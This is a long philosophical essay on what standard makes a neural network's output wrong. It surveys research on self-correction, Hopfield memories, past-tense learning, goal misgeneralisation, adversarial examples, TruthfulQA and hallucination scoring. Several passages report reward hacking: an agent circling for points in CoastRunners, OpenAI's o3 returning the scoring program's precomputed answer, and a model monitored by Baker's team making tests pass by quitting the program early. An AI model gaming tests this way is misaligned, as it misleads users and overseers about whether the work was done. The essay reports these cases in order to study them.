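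When the parity check fails, the receiver can stop the alarm by requesting the letter again or by flipping the parity bit to make the total even. Both produce a message that passes, but only someone who understands what the check is for has a reason to prefer requesting the letter again.

This suggests that a system which grasps a standard, and doesn't merely respond to an alarm, should be able to recognise that an output may pass the check and still be wrong. It should also be able to find the mistake by another method, and suspect the check itself when the two methods disagree. And it should correct the output even when silencing the alarm would be easier. The first ability is close to Davidson's contrast between what someone believes and what is so, and the last is what Haugeland insists on. None of these abilities obviously requires speech or suffering, and all come in degrees.

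### Models that catch their own errors

Researchers have looked inside language models for signals that a statement is false. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small classifier to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations as it processed them. Its average accuracy was between 71 and 83 per cent, depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that classifiers of this kind did badly on negated versions of the statements. The classifiers had probably learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth.

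In 2025, Anqi Zhang and colleagues studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They trained a classifier to predict, from a model's activations, whether each intermediate answer was correct. When they stopped the model as soon as the classifier gave a high probability that an answer was correct, the model produced 24 per cent less text with no loss of accuracy. So the activations carried information about correctness that the model was not fully using. Bickhard could say that this information was a signal for the researchers and not for the model.

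Another 2025 experiment partly answers that complaint. Anthropic researchers found that one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, has a mechanism that leads it to decline questions about people by default, and that familiar names switch this mechanism off. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin played, a name it did not know, and artificially activated the features for familiar names. The model answered that he played chess. Here the signal does control what the model itself does. But it tracks whether a name is familiar, and the model can easily give a false answer about a familiar name.

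Early attempts to get models to correct themselves went badly. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school-level arithmetic problems and improve them. Its score fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89 after two. When the researchers used the answer key to decide when it should try again, the score rose to 97.5. The model could sometimes correct a mistake that the researchers had identified, but without their help it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

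Training can make a model better at correcting its own answers. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a model two attempts at competition mathematics problems, with no outside feedback in between. Before training that rewarded improvement between attempts, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6 per cent on the first attempt to 41.4 per cent on the second. After that training, it rose from 60 to 64.4 per cent.

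The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct final answers and for laying out its work in a set format, without giving it examples of checking. Its score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and it increasingly stopped mid-solution to re-examine an earlier step. Such re-examination counts as recognising a mistake only if the revision fixes the step that was wrong. Zichen Liu and colleagues soon found that models without this training also produced phrases such as "let me check", often with no improvement in the answer, so writing "wait" is no better evidence of having found a mistake than a parity alarm is.

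Ken Tsui tested this more directly in 2025 by planting identical errors in a user's message and in what appeared to be the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen models without training in reasoning corrected the errors in their own text nearly two-thirds less often than those in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. The models could therefore recognise the error, but usually nothing prompted them to look for it. This fits the view's distinction between having a standard and applying it to oneself, and shows that a model that has a standard may need little more to apply it to itself.

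By 2026 the best evidence that AI systems can recognise mistakes came from much harder work. The AI agents that formalised the classification of finite simple groups had a proof checker to reject faulty steps, and their work exposed an error that specialists had missed for decades. The AI that found mistakes in published papers for Castillo-Ramirez had no proof checker. These cases show that AI systems can do more than repeat what most people accept, and that they can find a mistake without being told where it is. Their performance is less impressive when nothing exposes a conflict. When the older Llama model that Barman and colleagues tested got a sum right, its answer usually contradicted its own written steps. Haugeland's chess player would not have accepted such a contradiction.

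Other evidence from 2025 suggests that a system can recognise a standard without insisting on it. OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker monitored a model during training on programming tasks, where it earned its reward when its code passed a set of tests. Sometimes it made the tests pass without solving the problem, for instance by making the program quit before the tests could fail. Its written reasoning distinguished the two, describing the real solution as hard and the trick as a way round it. In terms of the parity bit example, the model recognised that an output could pass the check and still be wrong, but it used the trick anyway.

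## Whether training gives a network a standard of correctness

Training pushes a network's outputs towards some results and away from others, so it might supply a standard that belongs to the network and not only to its owners. One reason for doubt is that the delta rule adjusts weights to bring the output closer to a target, whether or not the target is true. One could reply that a network errs whenever its output departs from what training rewarded, even if the target was false. But some networks learn without targets, and others have targets that fit several different rules.

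### A memory and its reverse

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that has no teacher and can recover a stored item from part of it, such as a full journal reference from "& Wannier, (1941)". Every unit connects to every other. Hopfield gave the units the values 1 and 0, but the arithmetic is easier with 1 and −1. To store a pattern, the network sets each weight by a simple rule:

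weight between two units = value of the first × value of the second

For the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), the weights between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4 are 1. The other four weights are −1.

The network recalls the pattern by updating its units one at a time. Each unit multiplies the values of the others by the weights connecting it to them, adds up the results, and takes the value 1 if the total is positive or −1 if negative. Suppose the network starts at (−1, 1, −1, −1), which has the wrong value for unit 1. That unit's total is (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3, so it switches to 1 and restores the pattern. After that nothing changes, because the totals for the four units are 3, 3, −3 and −3.

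If the network starts at the reverse, (−1, −1, 1, 1), the total for unit 1 is (1 × −1) + (−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = −3, so the unit stays at −1. The other units stay as they are for the same reason. Hopfield assigned each state an energy, a number that never rises as the units update. The energy is −6 for both the pattern and its reverse, and either 0 or 2 for the other fourteen states.

The reverse of a stored pattern is exactly as stable as the pattern itself, though textbooks often call it a "spurious memory". Storing the reverse would have produced the same weights, because −1 × −1 equals 1 × 1. We therefore can't tell from the finished network which of the two somebody meant to store, and we need to know that to call either one spurious.

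Hopfield's own list was longer because it included the reverse of each stored pattern. He stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units, which gave him ten "nominal" stable states. About 85 per cent of runs from random starting points ended in one of the ten, and another 10 per cent ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". Counting the reverses as spurious would roughly halve his success rate, even though the runs would be the same.

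Suppose an engineer means to store (1, 1, −1, −1) but types every sign the wrong way round. The weights come out the same as they would have without the slip, so the network will always behave the same way too. If the engineer's intention is the standard, the reversed pattern is spurious. If the standard is what was actually typed in, the reversed pattern is the real memory and the intended one is spurious. Both are memories if the standard is the network's own regularities. We can't choose between the patterns by counting how often the network ends in each, because it ends in both equally often from a random start.

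This favours the view that makers and users set the standard. On the historical view, the standard could come from what the engineer typed, but the rule writes the weights in a single step, so nothing in the network survived because it worked. No experiment on the network could distinguish what the engineer intended from what the engineer typed, so somebody would have to find the list and ask the engineer.

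### New pictures as failed memories

A Hopfield network can store only about 0.15 patterns per unit before its recall fails badly. Overloaded networks settle into states that match none of the stored patterns, and researchers long regarded these states as defects. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, argues that creativity begins with such states in diffusion models, which make pictures by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

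Pham compared each generated picture with the nearest training picture and the nearest other picture from the same model. A picture counted as memorised if it nearly matched a training picture, spurious if it matched no training picture but the model kept producing it, and generalised if it matched neither. Models trained on few pictures could only reproduce them. As the training set grew, spurious pictures appeared, then declined as generalised ones took over. In a small-scale version using points on a circle, a model with 2 training points reproduced them, one with 9 produced its first spurious points, and one with 1,000 produced points all round the circle.

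*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) describes generalisation as "a failure of storing all of the data points as memories". The training signal supports that description, because a model that perfectly reproduced its training pictures would fully meet the training objective. But most people who use a diffusion model want new pictures, so for them a near-copy of somebody's photograph is the failure. The model's own regularities give a third way to group the pictures. Memorised and spurious pictures both attract the model from a wide range of nearby starting points, while generalised pictures attract it from a narrower range, so by this measure spurious pictures count as memories just as memorised ones do.

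Pham claims that spurious pictures mark the start of generalisation, but not that they cause it. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025), an earlier report of the effect, also leaves open whether they are blends of training pictures. Neither question affects whether a spurious picture is an error. That depends on whether someone wanted the network to reproduce its training pictures or to make new ones, which again supports the view that makers and users set the standard of correctness.

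### A network that learned the past tense

Training with a teacher seems to remove the difficulty, because every example comes with a right answer. Young children first say "went", later say "goed", and eventually return to "went". Many psychologists had taken "goed" as evidence that the child had discovered the rule "add -ed". In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland tried to show that a network containing no such rule could go through the same stages.

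Rumelhart and McClelland's network had 460 input units and 460 output units, each standing for a combination of features in neighbouring sounds. They trained it with a simpler relative of the delta rule, in which every change to a weight was a single step up or down. When an output unit matched its target, they considered the model to be "doing the right thing".

The network began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and saw each ten times. Then 410 more verbs joined them, 334 of which were regular, and the network saw all 420 another 190 times. It did well on the irregular verbs at first. When the new verbs arrived, forms such as "goed" became stronger than the correct ones for about twenty rounds, and then gradually lost ground. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. (The chapter's closing summary says 460 verbs, apparently confusing them with the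 units, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* repeats the figure. It is no more correct for appearing twice.)

Rumelhart and McClelland then froze the weights and tested 86 verbs that the network had never seen. The table gives four of its answers.

| Verb | Network's answer | As English | As an imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| weep | wept | Right | Good |
| catch | catched | Wrong | Good, since children say it |
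| type | typted | Wrong | Uncertain, though Rumelhart and McClelland expected people to do this occasionally |
| mail | membled | Wrong | Bad |

The network could give several answers to one verb, each with a strength, and Rumelhart and McClelland considered those above a threshold. For six of the 72 regular verbs in the test, including "jump" and "pump", the network produced no answer that strong. The correct form passed the threshold for 60 of the other 66. In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince replied that the network had got 24 of the 72 wrong. They counted as failures the six verbs with no answer above the threshold and every verb for which a wrong form passed it, even if the right one did too. The same outputs are thus 91 per cent right on the first count and 67 per cent on the second. Pinker and Prince's count seems fairer for a model of a speaker, who has to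 say something and can say only one thing at a time.

They also objected that no part of the network stood for "any verb", so it could not add "-ed" to a verb regardless of how the verb sounded. The verbs it failed on tended to sound alike, which suggests that it had learned patterns of sound and not the general rule. It could just as easily have learned a rule found in no human language, such as adding "t" to verbs that begin with "b".

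Rumelhart and McClelland could answer that children don't follow the rule reliably either. In Jean Berko's 1958 study, young schoolchildren gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. But this answer uses a different standard, since Rumelhart and McClelland were comparing the network with a child, while Pinker and Prince were comparing it with an adult.

The dispute over what networks can do has ended. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell argued that more modern networks escape most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms, and today's chatbots rarely get the past tense of "mail" wrong. The dispute about children lasted longer. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote after 25 years that it was not clear who had "won", and *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) still examines how networks learn patterns that have exceptions.

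### By what standard "goed" is wrong

For the child, the obvious standard is the usage of the people around her, as in spelling. That usage can change, as it did with "apron". Pinker and Prince mention that "crow" became regular only in the last few hundred years, and the first people to say "crowed" instead of "crew" were as wrong as a child who says "goed".

It is less clear whether the child has this standard herself. Rumelhart and McClelland describe an experiment in which Stan Kuczaj asked children between three and nine whether sentences sounded silly. The children judged 70 per cent of the sentences correctly for verbs like "hit", which doesn't change in the past tense, but only 31 per cent for verbs like "eat". Most of their mistakes were accepting forms such as "eated", which apparently sounded fine to many of them.

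But children don't say such things often. Gary Marcus and colleagues (1992) examined the speech of 83 children and found that the median child used the wrong regular form in only 2.5 per cent of irregular past tenses. They argued that the child knows the irregular form should replace the regular one, but sometimes fails to remember it in time and falls back on the rule. If so, "goed" is a slip, and the competence view describes it well. One could test this on a child in the same week that she says "goed". If it is a slip, she should object when a puppet says it, and hearing "went" a minute earlier should make her less likely to say "goed" herself. If "goed" is simply what she has learned so far, she should accept it from the puppet.

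By the training signal, "goed" was always wrong, because the target for "go" was always "went". Judged by the network's own regularities, however, regularised forms like "goed" counted as correct for about twenty rounds, because they were its normal response. The same weights handled every verb, and at that point they favoured the regular pattern, so nothing was interfering with a correct memory. The designers' intentions support both verdicts. They wanted the network to learn English, but they also wanted it to behave like a child, and a network that never preferred "goed" would have disappointed them.

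Agreement with children's mistakes supports Rumelhart and McClelland's theory, but it doesn't make the network's answers right. A simulation, like the list kept by Anscombe's detective, should match what people actually do, so if children say "goed", the simulation should too. Turing's machine was in a similar position when it gave a false sum to pass for a person.

Even as a simulation, the network matches children only partly. It got worse at irregular verbs when Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 verbs to its training at once. They admitted that this schedule exaggerated the change, though they pointed out that children's vocabularies do grow suddenly. Pinker and Prince rejected the explanation. A network can make the same mistakes as a child for different reasons. McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* later listed observations that could distinguish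 the theories. If children acquire a rule, regular endings should appear suddenly and apply to all verbs alike, but if they learn as the network did, the change should be gradual and depend on a verb's sound and meaning. These observations would show how children come to say "goed", but not what makes it wrong.

A learner can also pick up the community's standard from frequency alone. Someone who keeps hearing "went" where "goed" would fit can conclude that people avoid "goed", an inference linguists call statistical preemption. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports causal evidence of this in language models. But the inference can mislead. Pinker and Prince observe that the past tense of "forgo" must be "forwent", yet hardly anybody feels able to say it, so a learner who treated a form's absence as evidence against it would reject a correct form.

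### The agent that ran past the coin

The past-tense targets allowed only one right answer for each verb, but an agent that learns from rewards may earn the same reward by following quite different rules. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies. The agent got 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

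The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue something other than the coin. An average score can hide it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and compared the trained agent with a routine that ignored the coin and only ran and jumped to the right. The routine still got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time, and the trained agent did less than four percentage points better.

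On the training levels, fetching the coin and running to the right earned the same rewards, so the rewards the agent received don't make either rule the correct one. The reward program does distinguish the two rules, because on a test level it would reward only fetching the coin. The agent failed by the standard of that program and of the designers' intention, but succeeded by the standard of its own regularities, because it reached the end of the level.

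In another experiment, the program does not determine which choice is correct. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". They are right to add the condition, because the training reward was for yellow lines and the new maze contained none. If the designers had never thought about red lines, their intention does not determine the correct choice either until they decide what they want. The view that makers set the standard explains why the condition is needed, but it also implies that sometimes there is no standard yet.

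A defender of the historical view might say that the coin, not the wall, produced the reward, so training kept the habit of running right because it led to coins. On that reading, the agent that runs past a coin resembles the frog that snaps at a lead pellet. But the agent also resembles Dretske's bacteria, because training selected for reaching coins by selecting for moving right.

Better labels would not remove this ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even when every label is correct, an agent may learn to predict the label a human engineer would give instead of the correct one. Similarly, a language model may track what raters believe the capital of Poland is instead of what it actually is.

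More varied training does change the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when two training goals shared a feature, reversing their order could also significantly change what the agent pursued. Two agents could therefore train on the same goals in a different order and acquire different regularities. If those regularities set the standard of correctness, ignoring a coin could be a mistake for one agent and correct for the other.

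The competence view would require that the agent was seeking the coin all along and something got in its way, which an experiment can test. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which guided the actor's training by estimating how much reward lay ahead. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 game images and found that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They also built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases.

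These results are evidence against a hidden ability to find coins. They also show that "the network's own regularities" may not form a single set, since the actor went wrong by the critic's estimates when it passed the wall. Here one part of the network evaluates what another part does, which is the closest any of these networks comes to having a standard of its own. But the critic valued the wall, which nobody wanted it to do, and its disagreement with the actor did not affect where the agent went.

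### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers can create an "adversarial example" by altering a photograph of a dog so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a network labels it "cat". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network was responding to real patterns in the photographs. Before then, many researchers took adversarial examples for a defect in the network.

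"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers made invisible changes to photographs until a network misclassified them, relabelled each with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, nearly all the labels were wrong. The new network still classified 63 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, in a test with ten categories where guessing would score 10 per cent. The changes that made the first network answer "cat", for example, must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats.

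A network that relies on these patterns makes no error by the standard of its training signal, because the patterns helped it match its labels. It is also correct by the standard of its own regularities, because it has detected a pattern that goes with cats. But the designers wanted it to identify the animal, and the animal is a dog. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a mismatch between a standard that people specify and the structure of the data.

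The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such patterns are real properties that people happen not to perceive, or artefacts of the way networks process images. The answer matters a good deal to a scientist who wants to learn from a network's discoveries. It matters less for deciding whether the label "cat" was wrong, because the label can be wrong even if the pattern is real. A dog with cat's whiskers glued to its nose is still a dog, and a network that calls it a cat has made a false statement, provided that people use the label for the animal and not for the whiskers.

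The patterns may also be more closely related to what people see than the first experiment suggested. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found them much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture, which suggests that they are partly a product of the training method. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates pictures that exploit patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

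Researchers could test this last distinction by training several networks separately on the same photographs and showing them all the same altered picture of a dog. If most of them label it "cat", the picture probably contains a pattern that training rewarded. The networks are then doing what they learned to do, and the label is wrong only because of what people use it to mean. If only one network labels it "cat", the competence view fits well, since that network can usually recognise a dog and something peculiar to its weights has interfered.

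### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The CoinRun agent would have scored badly on the test levels if it had still been receiving rewards. Other agents score very well while failing at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent higher on average than human players, even though its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

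Here the training signal and the designers' intention conflict over the behaviour that training produced. Circling was better than racing according to the signal, but it was a failure according to the designers' intention. The agent's own regularities match the signal, which is unsurprising because the signal shaped them.

This boat is harder for the historical view to explain than the coin. Training kept the circling because it scored points, so on this view scoring points is what the circling is for, and it did that very well. A defender can say that the designers made the error, which Fresco and Primiero would call an error of design. That seems right about the reward, but the boat still doesn't race, and the designers would naturally say that the agent plays the game wrong. An arcade player who wanted only to beat the high score could use the same trick and would be playing well. The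 difference is in what people want from the game, as the view about makers and users would predict.

Recent language models can describe the intention they have failed to meet, which Rumelhart and McClelland's network could not do when it produced "goed". In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when it had to write a fast program, sometimes retrieved and returned the answer that the scoring program had already calculated. When METR asked the model whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten. The model that Bowen Baker and colleagues monitored drew a similar distinction between its behaviour and what was wanted, in its written reasoning while it was still in training.

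This gives some support to the view that ties error to recognition, since the model could apply a standard that was not part of its reward. But it might only have been reporting what users generally want, without being guided by it. To test whether the standard affects the model's behavior, researchers could make the trick and the honest solution equally easy and reward them equally. A model that follows only the reward would then have no reason to prefer either, while one that also has the user's standard should choose the honest solution, even when the trick becomes slightly more rewarding.

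## Whether a language model errs when the likeliest answer is false

Suppose someone gives a base model the words "If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of". People who write this nearly always continue with "bad luck", so a well-trained base model gives those words a very high probability. The model predicts the text correctly, even though the completed sentence is false.

The two verdicts conflict only when somebody treats the output as an answer. If a superstitious aunt in a novel is saying what happens when you smash a mirror, "bad luck" is the right continuation and nobody has made a false claim. But a person who asks a chatbot the same question wants to know what actually happens, and by that person's standard the same words are wrong. The boat that circled for points also did well by its training signal but didn't race as people wanted. In the mirror case, the mismatch comes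 from what people wrote.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) answered, "You smash a mirror." The largest version, which has 500 times as many weights, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

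Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the training text. One example is the answer that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, which a better predictor should give more often. They contrast such answers with GPT-3's answer to 1241 × 123, which was 14,812 instead of 152,643. Nothing in the training text makes 14,812 likely, so a better predictor should give it less often.

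The results mostly fitted this. The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, and a person with internet access on 94 per cent. Larger models generally did worse, although they did better on similarly worded trivia questions. The low scores are partly due to the design, because 437 of the questions were those left after Lin and colleagues discarded any that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. The scoring counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the person's.

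Changing the training target helped much more than making the predictor bigger. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model did only slightly better on these questions than GPT-3.5 but improved greatly after training on people's ratings. Once raters mark down the answer about bad luck, that answer is wrong by the training signal as well as false.

### When a likely sentence gets in the way

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Every coded message has exactly one decoding, so it shouldn't matter how common the hidden sentence is.

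McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of enciphered messages correctly when the hidden sentence was a likely one and 13 per cent when it was unlikely. It decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". How common the cipher was also mattered. Internet forums hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places through the alphabet, but hardly anyone uses a shift of 12. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

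Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, suggests why. The probability of a decoding, given the coded message, is proportional to

P(message | decoding) × P(decoding)

The first factor measures how well the decoding fits the coded letters, and the second how common the decoded sentence is. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every sentence except the right one, so the second makes no difference. But suppose a model's grasp of the letters is imperfect, so that the first factor is 0.9 for the right sentence and 0.1 for a rival that is 100 times as common. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 10, and the rival wins easily. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models carry out this calculation, only that they behave somewhat as if they did.)

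The cipher errors differ from the mirror case, where "bad luck" is a good prediction. When a document contains a coded message followed by its decoding, the decoding is usually correct, so "Annabeth" is a bad prediction as well as a wrong answer. The cipher errors are closer to the speaker's "the keys to the cabinet is", where something nearby pulls the output away from what the rule requires.

Models do better when they work through the steps before answering, as that comparison would suggest. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) found that GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32 per cent when it wrote out its steps. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering. It decoded 92 per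 cent of the likeliest sentences and 47 per cent of the least likely, and tended to use more text on the unlikely ones. A current model can avoid the problem by writing and running a short program, which decodes "Annathon" as easily as "Annabeth".

### False answers from true text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that removing falsehoods from the training text would not be enough to prevent false answers, because imitation is not their only cause. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for a plausible falsehood from a language model.) They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn.

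Their argument rests on a comparison between producing statements and judging them. Take all the plausible statements and divide them into V valid ones and E errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to errors. Now set it a test of judgement, in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. We can turn the model into a judge by passing a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

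error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

For birthdays, V/E is about 0.005, because each question has 364 wrong dates and at most two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the gap between the share of the training text that the judge would pass and the share of the model's own output that it would pass. Training on text tends to keep δ small, because if there were a gap, scaling all the probabilities above 1/E up or down together would reduce the loss. So if the judge misjudges 10 per cent of the statements about birthdays, a well-calibrated model will get nearly 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

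The judge can go wrong by passing an error or by failing a valid statement. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, and the judge passes it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The model therefore produces the errors that pass at least twice as often as they appear in the test. The judge fails a valid statement when the model gives it a probability of 1/E or less. If the model is calibrated, the total probability it gives to all statements at or below this threshold is about the same as their total in the training text. Little of this probability can belong to valid statements, because there are only V of them and each has at most 1/E, so the rest belongs to errors.

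Kalai and colleagues make the bound more concrete for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, by using an estimate devised by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a text are for people whose birthdays it gives only once, then about a fifth of later mentions will be for people whose birthdays it doesn't give. A calibrated base model can only guess those, so it should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts further terms which, leaving δ aside, come to about one percentage point with a billion training examples. With a million examples they come to 12 points, which would reduce the lower bound from 20 per cent to about 8.

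It isn't obvious that a base model has made a mistake in such a case. If it has no information about someone's birthday, its best prediction is to give each date roughly equal probability, and nothing about those probabilities is false. The falsehood appears when a program picks one of the dates and prints it without the odds. Similarly, a weather forecaster could soundly estimate a 30 per cent chance of rain, then mislead people by rolling a die and announcing rain as a fact.

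The theorem allows for systems that never give false answers. A program that used a table of known answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would be one, though it would predict text very badly. The theorem also leaves open what makes a statement an error. Its proof holds for any division of statements into valid ones and errors, even one that counts the mirror superstition as valid.

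### What a wrong answer should cost

Companies train base models further, partly to stop them making things up. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing that remains to the tests companies use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. If two models can answer the same questions without guessing, and only one guesses at the rest, that one gets the higher score.

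They propose charging for wrong answers and telling the model the price. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost k points and "I don't know" earn 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering, which is more than 0 when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above some threshold t, we set k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives k = t/(1 − t).

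For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70 per cent it can expect 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 and should decline. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but by their own formula that belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

The rule separates a false answer from a bad decision to answer. A model that is rightly 80 per cent sure of each answer will still be wrong one time in five while following the rule. These are errors of conclusion from a system that is working properly, like those of Turing's machine that generalises from what it has observed. A model that declines to answer when it is 90 per cent sure breaks the rule, although it says nothing false.

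Somebody still has to choose the threshold t. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty for a wrong answer would ideally reflect the harm it does, but they think this is impractical because the harm varies with the user and the task. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. That seems reasonable for comparing models, but it is less helpful when a pharmacist and a quiz player use the same chatbot and want very different thresholds.

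### Which model guesses most

The testing firm Artificial Analysis already runs a test that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The net score adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. When the firm introduced the test (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025), all but three of the models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

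The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly as a share of all those it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. According to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 per cent in November, although only one model answered more questions correctly.

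That model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which at its highest setting got 79 per cent right and had a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12 per cent wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 57 per cent. Whether it is reliable depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The table compares it with an invented model that gets fewer answers right but has Argon's hallucination rate of 4 per cent.

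| | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Cautious model (invented) | 60% | 1.6% | 60 | 58.4 | 55.2 | 45.6 |

Fable wins in the first two scoring columns and loses in the last two, with the same answers. In practice, it might decline to answer more often if the instructions announced a penalty of 9, which is why Kalai and colleagues want instructions to state the penalty.

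The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gets better. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 25. Its rate is 50 per cent. If it then learns the answers to the 25 it declined, its rate becomes 100 per cent, although it makes no new false claims. A lower rate does not prove that a model knows more, either. One of the lowest rates in the firm's results, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

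Rates from different months also need to be compared with care because the set of questions can change. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had lowered the rate from 92 per cent to 51. Its successor's rate in November was 59 per cent, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's models had started guessing more, because Artificial Analysis had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy.

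Also, these wrong answers are not necessarily all guesses. A model might give a wrong date because it assigns no date a high probability, or because a misprint in many documents has led it to assign the wrong date a probability near one. The rate counts both errors the same way, but a penalty for wrong answers would discourage only the first.

### Hallucination relative to a stated world

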